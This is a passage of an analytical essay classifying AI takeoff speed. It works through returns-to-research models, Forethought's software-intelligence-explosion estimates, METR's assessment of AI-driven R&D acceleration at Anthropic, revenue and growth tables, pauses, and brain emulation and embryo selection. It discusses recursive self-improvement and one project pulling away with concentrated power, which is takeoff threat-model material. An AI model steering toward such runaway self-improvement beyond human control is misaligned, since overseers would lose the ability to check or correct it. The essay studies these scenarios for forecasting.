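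The length of the first doubling matters just as much, because the total time is proportional to it. A takeoff lasting days, which is fast in Bostrom's sense, requires a very short first doubling. If the first doubling takes 2 days, ten doublings take about 9 days when λ − β is 0.3 and about 61 days when it is −0.3.

An overhang can also shorten the takeoff in this model. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, which gives the 121-month takeoff, and the developers suddenly get ten times as much hardware to run AI researchers on, research effort rises tenfold and stays there. Every doubling becomes about 3.2 times as fast, and the total falls to 38 months, which moves the takeoff from the edge of slow to clearly moderate. A content overhang that made the software eight times as good overnight would skip only the first three doublings, saving 15 months. Both are one-off gains, as Grace says, but the extra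 hardware continues to speed up research after the AI first gets it. Neither overhang changes whether later doublings get longer or shorter.

### The Forethought estimates

The difference between λ and β is therefore worth estimating. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to do so in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought. A "software intelligence explosion" is a period in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without needing more or better chips.

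The number r measures the returns to software research. It is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If doubling that effort makes software four times as good, r is 2. In the model above, r equals λ/β. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

The evidence comes from the history of algorithms, especially in image recognition, where researchers at Epoch AI compared efficiency gains with the growth of research effort. Davidson then adjusted for differences between that history and automated research. For instance, better software can make each AI researcher smarter as well as cheaper to run, which raises r, while a fixed supply of computing power for experiments lowers it. His central estimate of r was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

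That range includes values of r both below and above 1, so it allows either answer to the question. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it is above 1 is about 58%. The next table shows the model's results for values from the range, again with a first doubling that takes 4 months, and with λ set at 0.5.

| r | λ − β | Time for 10 doublings |
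|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.75 | 88 years |
| 1 | 0 | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.08 | 31 months |
| 3.6 | 0.36 | 17 months |

One uncertain parameter is enough to move the scenario from Bostrom's slow class well into his moderate one. Going from the central estimate to the top of the parameter's range shortens the takeoff by only 14 months, while going to the bottom lengthens it by more than 85 years.

The 88-year figure assumes no growth in hardware, so it isn't a forecast for low r. If the hardware for running AI researchers doubled every year, software would settle at one doubling every 18 months even at r = 0.4, and the ten doublings would take less than 15 years. A weak software loop can slow a takeoff a great deal, but building more computers still brings progress.

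The data are a bigger problem, because research effort, spending on computers and the quality of algorithms all rose together in the past. That makes it hard to tell how much of the progress came from cleverer ideas and how much from running more experiments. Automated researchers on fixed hardware would produce more ideas without being able to run more experiments. It's also not clear that efficiency at recognising images follows the same curve as efficiency at other tasks, such as choosing research projects.

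In their 2025 paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Tom Houlden used r to estimate how fast AI would progress. They ran a model many times with different values of three inputs: how much full automation initially speeds up software progress, the returns r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Their overall guess was about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than 3 years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than 10. These are years of progress at recent rates, from hardware and software combined.

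Three years of progress in one year would be a large acceleration, but it wouldn't necessarily be enough to get from AGI to superintelligence. These odds make a takeoff that lasts most of a year or longer more plausible than one that lasts a weekend. The three-year figure is also far lower than AI 2027's forecast, which averages 157 years of progress per year. AI 2027 counts only software progress, but that hardly explains the whole gap.

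Readers of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* criticized one input, the distance to the limits. One author had estimated it by interviewing people for their guesses about how far AI could surpass the brain's efficiency, then asking others to review those guesses. Replying to a critic, the author accepted that the real uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulations. A wider range would raise the probability of very dramatic explosions, because some runs would have much further to go before the gains ran out. It would make little difference where r is below 1, because those runs slow down long before they reach any limit.

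### Experiments, training runs and the physical world

The simple model leaves out the time researchers spend waiting for experiments. A million automated researchers with no more computers than before might spend most of their time waiting to use one.

One way to include this is to let research effort depend equally on the number of AI researchers and on the computing power for experiments. If computing power is fixed, doubling the researchers multiplies effort by only the square root of 2. With λ = 1 and β = 0.7, and no bottleneck, λ − β is 0.3 and improvement is explosive, with ten doublings taking 19 months. The bottleneck in effect halves λ to 0.5. Although ideas are no harder to find, the difference falls to −0.2 and improvement slows down, with each doubling taking longer than the last and all ten taking 81 months.

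Eth and Davidson don't think this objection is decisive. Automated researchers could choose experiments more carefully, learn more from each one and test ideas on smaller models. Better software also reduces the computing power that many experiments need. If every experiment needed half as much computing power whenever A doubled, the number of experiments would grow with A and the bottleneck would disappear. This reply works best for ideas that developers can test on a small scale. It is much weaker for ideas that show their value only in the largest models, because developers tend to use more efficient training to build a better model with the same computing power. The crux seems to be how much AI research depends on ideas of the second kind. Companies could measure this by restricting researchers' computing power and seeing how much their progress slows.

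The model assumes that the AI doing the research improves continuously, but developers may need months to train each new version. Suppose no doubling can take less than 3 months. In the accelerating case, the first two doublings take 4 and 3.2 months and the other eight take 3 months each, so the total is 31 months instead of 19. The takeoff is still moderate, but a minimum like this rules out a takeoff of days.

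A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* compared an AI with a person, who needs about 16 years to develop full reasoning ability and another 20 to become a head hardware architect. The comparison overstates the delay, since developers can train a model once and then copy it. Eth and Davidson add that developers can use some efficiency gains to shorten training runs, and that some improvements, such as better tools for an existing model, don't need a new run. The minimum delay should therefore fall over time, but a fall from months to hours before the takeoff was well under way would be surprising.

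The slowest steps are usually physical. *Superintelligence 6* reports Kevin Kelly's criticism that speeding up thought can't speed up progress very much, because slower processes soon become the bottleneck. This is convincing for medicine, where a trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse, and for any new chip that needs a new factory. It's less convincing for software research on existing chips, where almost every step happens inside a computer. An AI could therefore become far better at programming and mathematics than at biology during the same few months. Whether the takeoff was over would then depend on whether superintelligence has to include biology.

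Running out of software improvements wouldn't necessarily end the takeoff either. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two wider feedback loops. In one, AI also designs better chips, and in the other, a "full-stack" explosion, it automates chip production as well. Both might start more gradually than a software explosion but could accelerate to very fast development. Finding that r is below 1 therefore rules out an explosion from software alone, but one driven by software, chips and factories together could still happen later.

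The loops also differ in how widely they would spread power. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, because a project that already has the chips needs little from anyone else. They expect a full-stack explosion to spread power over many countries and industries. If they are right, a high value of r makes a takeoff more likely to be fast by the local criterion, with one project pulling away, as well as short in calendar time. A low value leaves much of the work to mines, power stations and chip factories that no single AI company owns.

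## Large language models and automated research: which class the evidence supports

Large language models are the only route on which forecasters can compare the theory of self-improvement with a record of real progress. Forecasters can't yet time the takeoff, because it probably hasn't started. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the work of the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capability index. The evidence therefore covers only the approach to AGI, and forecasters have to extrapolate from it to classify the takeoff as slow or fast.

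### Two measures of capability

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) gives each AI model a single score based on many benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that took several of them. Globaia, which charts the data, explains that only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and old scores can move by a few points whenever Epoch adds new results.

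Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly since September 2024, at 14 points a year. That month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. More recent scores fit the trend. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released two years later. The increase is a little under 15 points a year.

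METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to picture. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that a model completes on half its attempts. METR fits a curve of success against task length, so it can also read off the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

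| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

Claude Opus 4.6 can complete tasks twice as long as GPT-5.2 can at a 50% success rate, but hardly any longer at an 80% success rate. The 80% comparison is more useful for assessing automated research because someone has to find and fix the failures.

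METR (2026) estimates that the 50% horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The estimate was 165 days with METR's previous set of tasks. The difference came from the tasks, not from any change in AI: old models scored lower on the new set and recent models scored higher. Changing the test therefore raised the measured pace by about a quarter, which is about as large as the effect of a modest acceleration in this series.

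The series also has an upper limit, because measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 already extends far above that limit, so METR's horizons can't show whether progress sped up later in 2026, when the dispute about self-improvement became interesting.

The two measures agree better than they seem to. The time horizon doubles every 131 days, or about 2.8 times a year, while the ECI rises 14 points a year, so 5 ECI points correspond to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Linear growth on the ECI isn't evidence that takeoff will be slow, because it corresponds to exponential growth in the length of task that AI can do, which increases sevenfold each year.

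### Acceleration, jumps or neither

The public record shows one clear acceleration, and it came before AI was doing much AI research. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizons also accelerated, by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward it for succeeding. The acceleration looks like the result of people finding a better method, so it is at most weak evidence for a feedback loop.

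There are no large jumps in language model capabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 doubled GPT-5.2's time horizon in about two months, while the earlier trend would have taken a little over four. That makes it roughly two months early by AI Impacts' method, and the confidence interval on its time horizon is wide enough that it may have arrived on trend. A jump equal to 10 years of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would be 140 points, or seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

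A jump and an acceleration can be hard to tell apart when they have just happened. Suppose a company's models improve by 14 points a year. If their scores jump by 7 points once and then rise at the old pace, they stay six months ahead of the old trend. If the pace doubles instead, the scores after six months are the same as in the first case, but after two years they are two years ahead of the old trend.

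Anthropic tracks progress with the AECI, its own version of the ECI, and at first reported a one-time jump with its Mythos models. In November 2026, it said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its report on tests of the model, that a "change of slope" now fitted better (quoted in Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). It changed its reading mostly because of unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue for a step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks the internal models rule that out.

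### The twofold speedup at Anthropic

The best evidence on those internal models comes from an 11-week investigation by METR, whose staff had access to much of Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main finding was that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

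METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the material could speed up other AI developers. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the evidence behind METR's judgement. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were themselves unsure how to fit the evidence together.

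Public estimates of the speedup vary with the data and the method. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave a speedup of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives METR's range for different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and METR's lower result when other companies' models are included. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version said a speedup of more than 2 was plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

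| Basis of the estimate | Speedup | Who calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | Anthropic |
| An indicator in the private August report | 1.97 | METR, from Anthropic's figures |
| AECI with unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | METR, from Anthropic's scores |
| The same question with other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | METR |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 | METR |
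| Mythos 5.2 system card | 1.88 (1.62 to 2.28) | Anthropic |

Every row depends at least partly on data that Anthropic supplied, so none of this is fully independent. The fall to 1.4 deserves more attention. It could mean that Anthropic is speeding up more than the industry as a whole. It could also mean that Anthropic started slowly and spent part of the year catching up, and METR does list an unusually low rate in 2023 to 2025 among the reasons its estimate may be too high. Another reason is that the AECI concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check. But METR also thinks it may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates have recently risen again.

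AI's share of the speedup is even less certain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the original pace without AI, so AI multiplies it by roughly 1.7.

Employees' own estimates are far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, double their estimate a few months earlier. METR reasonably considered the polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) noted a case in which people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. Doing a job much faster also may not speed up the company much if that job wasn't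 what held it up.

Code output is a firmer measure, though Anthropic reports it too. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. The result depends on a line of code being worth as much as it was before, and on how much of the job is coding. In one simple model, if coding accounts for a third of the value of a researcher's work, eight times the code doubles output (8<sup>1/3</sup> = 2). If it accounts for a quarter, output rises to 1.7 times its earlier level.

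Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2, so it has practical consequences whether the true figure is slightly above or below that. Anthropic judged in the Mythos 5.2 card that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, although 32 of 100 recalculations of the trend came out at 2 or more. It then declared in its stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the early-warning threshold. For classifying a takeoff, the difference between 1.88 and 2.05 matters very little compared with whether the number keeps rising.

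### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI can double the pace of AI research without starting an explosion. An explosion requires the acceleration to sustain itself, which is a much stronger condition. In July 2026, METR announced an economic paper, introduced by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, that models how AI may accelerate research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

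While people still do part of the research, they limit its pace, and progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the work, whether the returns to research are good or bad. If AI does half of all research instantly, the pace doubles; at 80% it rises fivefold, and at 96% it rises 25-fold. Only when little is left to take over does the pace depend mainly on the returns, and progress would then slow down if they were poor.

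Anthropic's figures suggest that it is still in the earlier period. In September 2026, the company's R&D Automation Index showed Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If Claude did that 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, progress would be only 1.35 times as fast. Most of the twofold speedup would therefore have to come from AI that assists people, which is also what Anthropic's staff told METR.

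Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The data has only two points, so the extrapolation can't be very precise. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 100% around February 2028. If it instead follows an S-curve, with the odds growing at the same rate as between February and August, it passes 90% by February 2027.

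The returns model gives some idea of what could follow full automation. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing power developers need to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year, which means software efficiency doubles every 4.6 months. If Anthropic's twofold speedup also applied to software efficiency, it would double every 2.3 months. The table starts the model at each pace, again using ten doublings as a proxy for the distance from AGI to superintelligence.

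| λ − β | Ten doublings, starting at 4.6 months each | Ten doublings, starting at 2.3 months each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (accelerating) | 22 months | 11 months |
| 0 (steady) | 46 months | 23 months |
| −0.3 (decelerating) | 141 months | 70 months |

A starting pace twice as fast halves every total and moves the decelerating case from the edge of Bostrom's slow class to the middle of his moderate class, but it doesn't help determine which row is right. METR's finding is about the starting pace, so it makes a takeoff of decades less likely but doesn't show that each doubling will come sooner than the last.

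### Whether computing power will limit the speed

Past AI progress provides a strong argument that computing power will limit how fast AI improves. That progress has come with ever larger training runs and ever more experiments, and nobody can get ten times as many chips by next month. METR's team started with a similar view and thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because of diminishing returns and the dependence on compute. *AI R&D Is Accelerating* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who follows the question closely, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

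*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the trend up to 2025, also gave a slowdown in 2026 and 2027 as its best guess. But it noted that companies had found methods, such as reinforcement learning, that added a lot of capability using a fraction of the total training compute. It expected substantial evidence either way in 2026.

Evidence from 2026 counts against a strict version of the compute argument. If capability could grow only as fast as computing power, Anthropic couldn't have doubled its pace without faster growth in training compute. The evidence doesn't rule out a milder version, since computing power was still growing at its usual rate. Arguments about a software explosion apply to a fixed stock of chips, and nobody has observed automated researchers accelerating progress under that condition. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further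 progress within 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail.

A year in which chip deliveries fell short would be a good natural experiment on whether compute limits AI progress. If the leading companies progressed at the same rate as before, the case for a compute limit would be much weaker. If their progress slowed roughly in line with the chip supply, that would be a reason to move the classification towards the bottom row of the table, however much of the research AI was doing by then.

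### The distance covered and the calendar

Davidson's second interval, in which the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate rises from 20% to 100%, is the only one that may already have begun. If "leading" a piece of work at Anthropic is close to what Davidson meant by being able to automate it, the company passed 20% in the summer of 2026. On Todd's extrapolation, the interval would then last about a year and a half, which is on the fast side of Davidson's forecast of only a 30% chance that it would take less than three years. The comparison is loose because Claude leads work under human supervision and in one company, while Davidson counted tasks that AI could take over entirely.

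Zvi judges that a twofold speedup in October 2026 puts reality several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, and that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until AI can improve itself without people. However, the scenario's next step is steep, with AI multiplying algorithmic progress by 5 in March 2027.

METR's figure covers all progress, including the part that comes from more computing power, so progress in algorithms has to be separated out first. If algorithms used to supply half of Anthropic's progress and computing power has kept contributing at its old rate, a doubling of the total means that progress in algorithms has tripled. If AI's share of that increase is METR's 80%, AI is multiplying progress in algorithms by about 2.1. That multiplier would have to reach 5 within five months to match the scenario, a much sharper rise than the record so far shows.

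The models still fall short of what the scenario requires. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and judged it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research at Anthropic. However, Anthropic reports that the model solves a clear majority of a set of research tasks that each represent about a month of unpublished academic work. These findings can both be true because full automation also requires deciding which problems to work on.

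Measured in calendar time, the evidence provisionally supports a "moderate" takeoff by Bostrom's thresholds. It is consistent with a takeoff of either 11 months or six years. A takeoff of days would require doubling times far shorter than any recorded, and one of several decades would require returns well below the lowest the model considers, or limits on hardware as well.

### Revenue and world output

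Large language models and automated research have so far had little effect on world output. The Bank of Canada (2026) projects that the world's potential output (what it can produce without overheating) will grow by 3.1% a year from 2026 to 2029. Christiano's slow takeoff requires output to double in four years, but at the projected rate it would grow by 13%, so his test can't yet classify this route as slow or fast.

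Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first months of 2026, it was growing at a rate that would multiply it by eight in a year.

Part of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of total revenue, because Anthropic has been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI only three- or fourfold. If one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 10% and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changes. Todd asks whether Anthropic can stay near tenfold growth once it makes up most of the total.

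In Christiano's simple model, where world output is human output plus AI output, such growth gives less support for a slow takeoff than one might expect from his view that large revenues before transformative AI would point that way. The table assumes that human output grows 3.1% a year and that AI output starts at 0.1% of it, roughly the share that $100 billion of revenue would make up in a world economy of a little over $100 trillion. It then continues each of Todd's growth rates until world output first doubles within a year.

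| AI output each year multiplies by | Years until the first doubling year begins | World output multiplied over the previous four years | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (the rate of 2024) | 6 | 2.02 | Slow, barely |
| 4.7 (the rate of 2025) | 4 | 1.53 | Fast |
| 8 (early 2026) | 2.5 | 1.31 | Fast |

The faster AI grows, the less time passes between when it noticeably raises world output and when it doubles it. These rows aren't forecasts. In the last row, AI is already a sixth of the size of the world economy when the doubling year begins. No industry has sustained eightfold growth until it reached that size, and chips and electricity would probably run short well before then. If growth falls to threefold or less as AI companies get bigger, the classification returns to slow, or to no takeoff.

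Revenue is also a poor measure of what AI adds to output. Competition can keep revenue low, and gains confined to part of the economy barely raise total output. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, notes that agriculture, manufacturing and computation each became vastly more productive, and people responded by spending a growing share of their money on things that hadn't, such as healthcare, education and restaurant meals. AI could avoid this pattern only by also becoming good at the work in sectors where productivity grows slowly. Todd's revenue figures don't show whether it is doing so, since a company can earn billions from programmers alone.

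### One company or several

There is no sign of a runaway leader among released models. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. At 14 points a year, that lead equals about seven weeks of progress. Lee's separate scores by subject put Astra ahead in mathematics, with 170, and Fable ahead in software engineering, by 167 to 164. If software skill drives self-improvement, Anthropic had the more useful lead.

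Unreleased models are the weak point in this evidence. METR learned of three that Anthropic had finished training between July and October, and outsiders can't compare them with whatever OpenAI and Google keep in house. A small lead could also grow quickly. If one company doubles its pace while its rivals don't speed up, it gains a year of progress at the old pace on them every year. Anthropic's redactions suggest it believes its methods would help competitors catch up, and keeping methods secret is one of the conditions under which Kokotajlo expects a leader to keep its lead.

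### Deliberate pauses

A pause lengthens a takeoff in calendar time without changing how hard AI is to improve. Governments could turn a three-week takeoff into a two-year one by halting training partway through. Under Bostrom's thresholds, the takeoff would then count as moderate, instead of fast or in the gap between fast and moderate. The danger of a very rapid advance once the halt ended would be the same as before.

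A pause can also build up the kind of hardware overhang that Altman expected from a long wait for AGI, which makes later progress faster. In the returns model with steady returns, a first doubling of 4 months and twice as much hardware for AI researchers every year, ten doublings take about 27 months without a pause and about 36 with a 12-month pause after the fifth. The pause adds nine months instead of twelve because the last five doublings go faster on the hardware built up during it. A pause that also stopped new data centres would add the full twelve months.

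A classification should record two durations, one with the pause and one without. "Three years, including one year of halted training" is more informative than "moderate", and it makes clear that the three years depend on people keeping to an agreement.

So far such agreement is only partial. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down on 12 September, during METR's investigation. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. METR's estimate for October was still twice the old pace. A call to slow down therefore isn't a reason to lengthen a forecast until measurements show an effect.

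### What would change the class

The case for a fast takeoff would be stronger if the speedup at Anthropic rose well past 2 and appeared at other companies too. The ECI for the whole industry would then rise faster than its current 14 points a year. The best evidence would be doubling times that kept shrinking after AI had taken over nearly all of the research, with no extra chips. Results that outsiders can count would also help, because they don't depend on a company's own scores. METR notes that Cunningham and Nate Rush have begun looking at public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for this purpose.

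The opposite pattern, in which Claude leads more and more of Anthropic's research while the pace stays near 2, would support a slow takeoff. It would mean problems were getting harder, or experiments scarcer, about as fast as AI was adding effort. A wide gap between benchmark scores and performance at ordinary jobs, like the one Hong found, would also support classifying takeoff as slow in terms of output if the gap lasted for years.

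| Criterion | Evidence by December 2026 | Provisional verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time from AGI to superintelligence | AGI not yet reached; the returns model at recent rates of progress gives about 11 months to 12 years | Moderate by Bostrom's thresholds, with a slow tail; the shortest cases are fast in everyday usage |
| Growth in world output | About 3% a year, while AI revenue multiplies several-fold | Unclassified; fast only if AI keeps growing more than threefold a year until it is a large part of the economy |
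| Smoothness | A straight line on the ECI since September 2024, and a steeper slope at Anthropic | Continuous |
| Lead of one project | About seven weeks between the top released models; unreleased models unknown | Many projects advancing together |
| Self-improvement | Roughly a twofold speedup at Anthropic, from the company's own data | Under way, with no evidence yet that it can sustain its own acceleration |

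## Whole brain emulation and biological enhancement: the usual slow label and the objections

People expect a slow takeoff from whole brain emulation and biological enhancement mainly because nobody can redesign a human brain within months, the way developers can redesign a language model and train a new version. A faithful computer copy of a brain would be almost as hard to redesign as the brain itself.

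### Who calls these routes slow

LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* lists three methods that could produce a soft takeoff lasting years or decades: whole brain emulation, biological enhancement and "software-based strong AGI". The last is surprising, because Yudkowsky expects AGI that programmers write from scratch to take off fastest. Software could still improve slowly if its learning algorithm needed more computing power than anyone had, or if it had to learn from real events as they happened. The entry lists only methods that could be slow, so it doesn't strictly contradict Yudkowsky, but it also doesn't show that emulation or enhancement must be slow.

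In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) thinks both de novo AGI and an emulation could improve their own code. He thinks de novo AGI could do so very fast, and that an emulation almost certainly couldn't keep up because the brain's architecture is messy and an emulation has to keep most of it to work. He also expects de novo AGI to have a higher ceiling, and says Bostrom likewise considers it the more powerful kind in the end.

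Eth gives no durations, so his claim is only a ranking. If de novo AGI took three days to reach superintelligence and emulations took ten times as long, emulations would take a month, which few people would call slow.

Yudkowsky made a similar point about emulations in his 2008 argument with Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the posts and many of the comments. Yudkowsky regarded emulations as people in silicon instead of carbon, and thought they would be hard to modify without superhuman intelligence. He considered Hanson's scenario of an economy run by emulations "more of the same but faster" and not an intelligence explosion.

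### The limits of biological enhancement

Biological enhancement best fits the slow label. In embryo selection, for example, parents create several embryos and implant the one whose genes predict the highest intelligence. Each additional embryo raises the expected gain by less than the one before. The table uses an invented standard deviation of 3 IQ points for the predictions across one couple's embryos.

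| Embryos to choose from | Expected gain over a random embryo |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 7.5 points |
| 1,000 | 9.7 points |

Selecting from 1,000 embryos instead of 10 only about doubles the gain. Much larger gains require the children to grow up and select among their own embryos. At 25 years per generation, about four rounds fit into a century. Choosing among ten embryos in each round would add about 18 IQ points in total, enough to produce a clever person but not a superintelligence.

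Testing is slow too. If geneticists change an embryo's genes, they have to wait about twenty years to measure the adult's intelligence, whereas an AI developer can test a new model the same day. Drugs for adults avoid this wait, but each drug still needs trials, and there is no reason to expect the tenth drug to help as much as the first.

Researchers might eventually shorten the process by breeding several generations of cells in a laboratory before implanting an embryo. That could compress a century of selection into a few years, but the child would still take two decades to grow up. Even this version would therefore probably take decades, which puts it in Bostrom's slow class.

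Enhanced people could also build AI, in which case the slow part may come before the takeoff. Suppose enhancement takes 30 years to produce an unusually able generation of scientists, who then build an AGI that reaches superintelligence in six months. The 30 years are part of the timeline to AGI, so only the six months count as takeoff.

### The last missing technology

An emulation requires a way to scan a brain, models of how its cells behave, and enough computing power to run it. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that a viable emulation also has to model some non-neuronal cells and the systems that modulate the brain's activity. How suddenly emulations arrive depends largely on which requirement people meet last.

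If computing power comes last, there should be plenty of warning. Researchers will already be able to emulate small animals, so everyone will know that the method works, and people can estimate when computers will be able to handle a human brain. The first human emulations will be few and expensive. If the models of neurons come last, a breakthrough may follow decades of apparently little progress. Computers will have kept improving in the meantime, creating a hardware overhang that lets people run many emulations straight away. If scanning comes last, the overhang is the same, but most of the emulations may be copies of the few people whose brains have been scanned.

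Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, roughly quantified these cases. He generated 100,000 scenarios with random values for the detail an emulation needs, the project's budget, the future price of computing, and the time that scanning and neuroscience take. He then repeated the simulation with older data on computer prices.

| Last technology to arrive | Share of scenarios, main data | Share of scenarios, older data |
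|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 56% | 32% |
| Scanning | 8% | 17% |
| Models of neurons | 35% | 51% |

The gradual case is more likely than not with the main data on past computer costs, but makes up only a third of the scenarios with the older data. The usual slow label therefore depends on which dataset is used. Most of the other inputs are Sandberg's own guesses, and he advises taking the predictions with "a great deal of salt".

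Sandberg also calculated how many emulations a million dollars would buy when the technology first arrives, since emulations start to compete economically with people at about one per million dollars. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, a million dollars buys between one thousandth of an emulation and one. If something else is last, a few hundred emulations is not unusual, and his most extreme scenarios go far beyond several billion. He wasn't sure how seriously to take those scenarios, since they require both an unexpectedly simple brain and a long delay in neuroscience.

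Energy demands could make a gradual takeoff even slower. In most of the scenarios, an emulation uses far more power than a brain, and in some it would use more electricity than the world currently produces.

The economist James Miller's contribution to the 2008 debate gives another reason to expect a long warning when computing power comes last. He imagined a group with $300 million that rents computers at off-peak times instead of buying them. If it needs them for only a thousand hours, it can use about $3 billion worth of hardware. By also running the emulation at a tenth of human speed, the group can demonstrate it when full-speed hardware would still cost $30 billion, or 100 times its budget. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the demonstration comes about 13 years before the group could afford to buy that hardware.

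Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower computers would make its impact more gradual. They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before anyone fully understands them, because more emulations would then exist from the start. Emulation arrives most suddenly in that order, with models of neurons coming last, so a sudden arrival isn't necessarily more dangerous. They think much also depends on computer security. If computing time is easy to steal, emulations are more likely to destabilise world politics, and a shortage of affordable hardware would limit their numbers less.

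### Copies and running speed

Suppose that in 2050 the hardware for one emulation at human speed costs $1 billion, and that the price halves every two years. If scanning and the neuron models are ready by 2050, $1 billion buys the hardware for one emulated person. The next table shows what it buys if the models are ready later.

| Models of neurons ready in | Emulations at human speed for $1 billion on the first day |
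|---|---|
| 2050 | 1 |
| 2060 | 32 |
| 2070 | about 1,000 |
| 2080 | about 33,000 |

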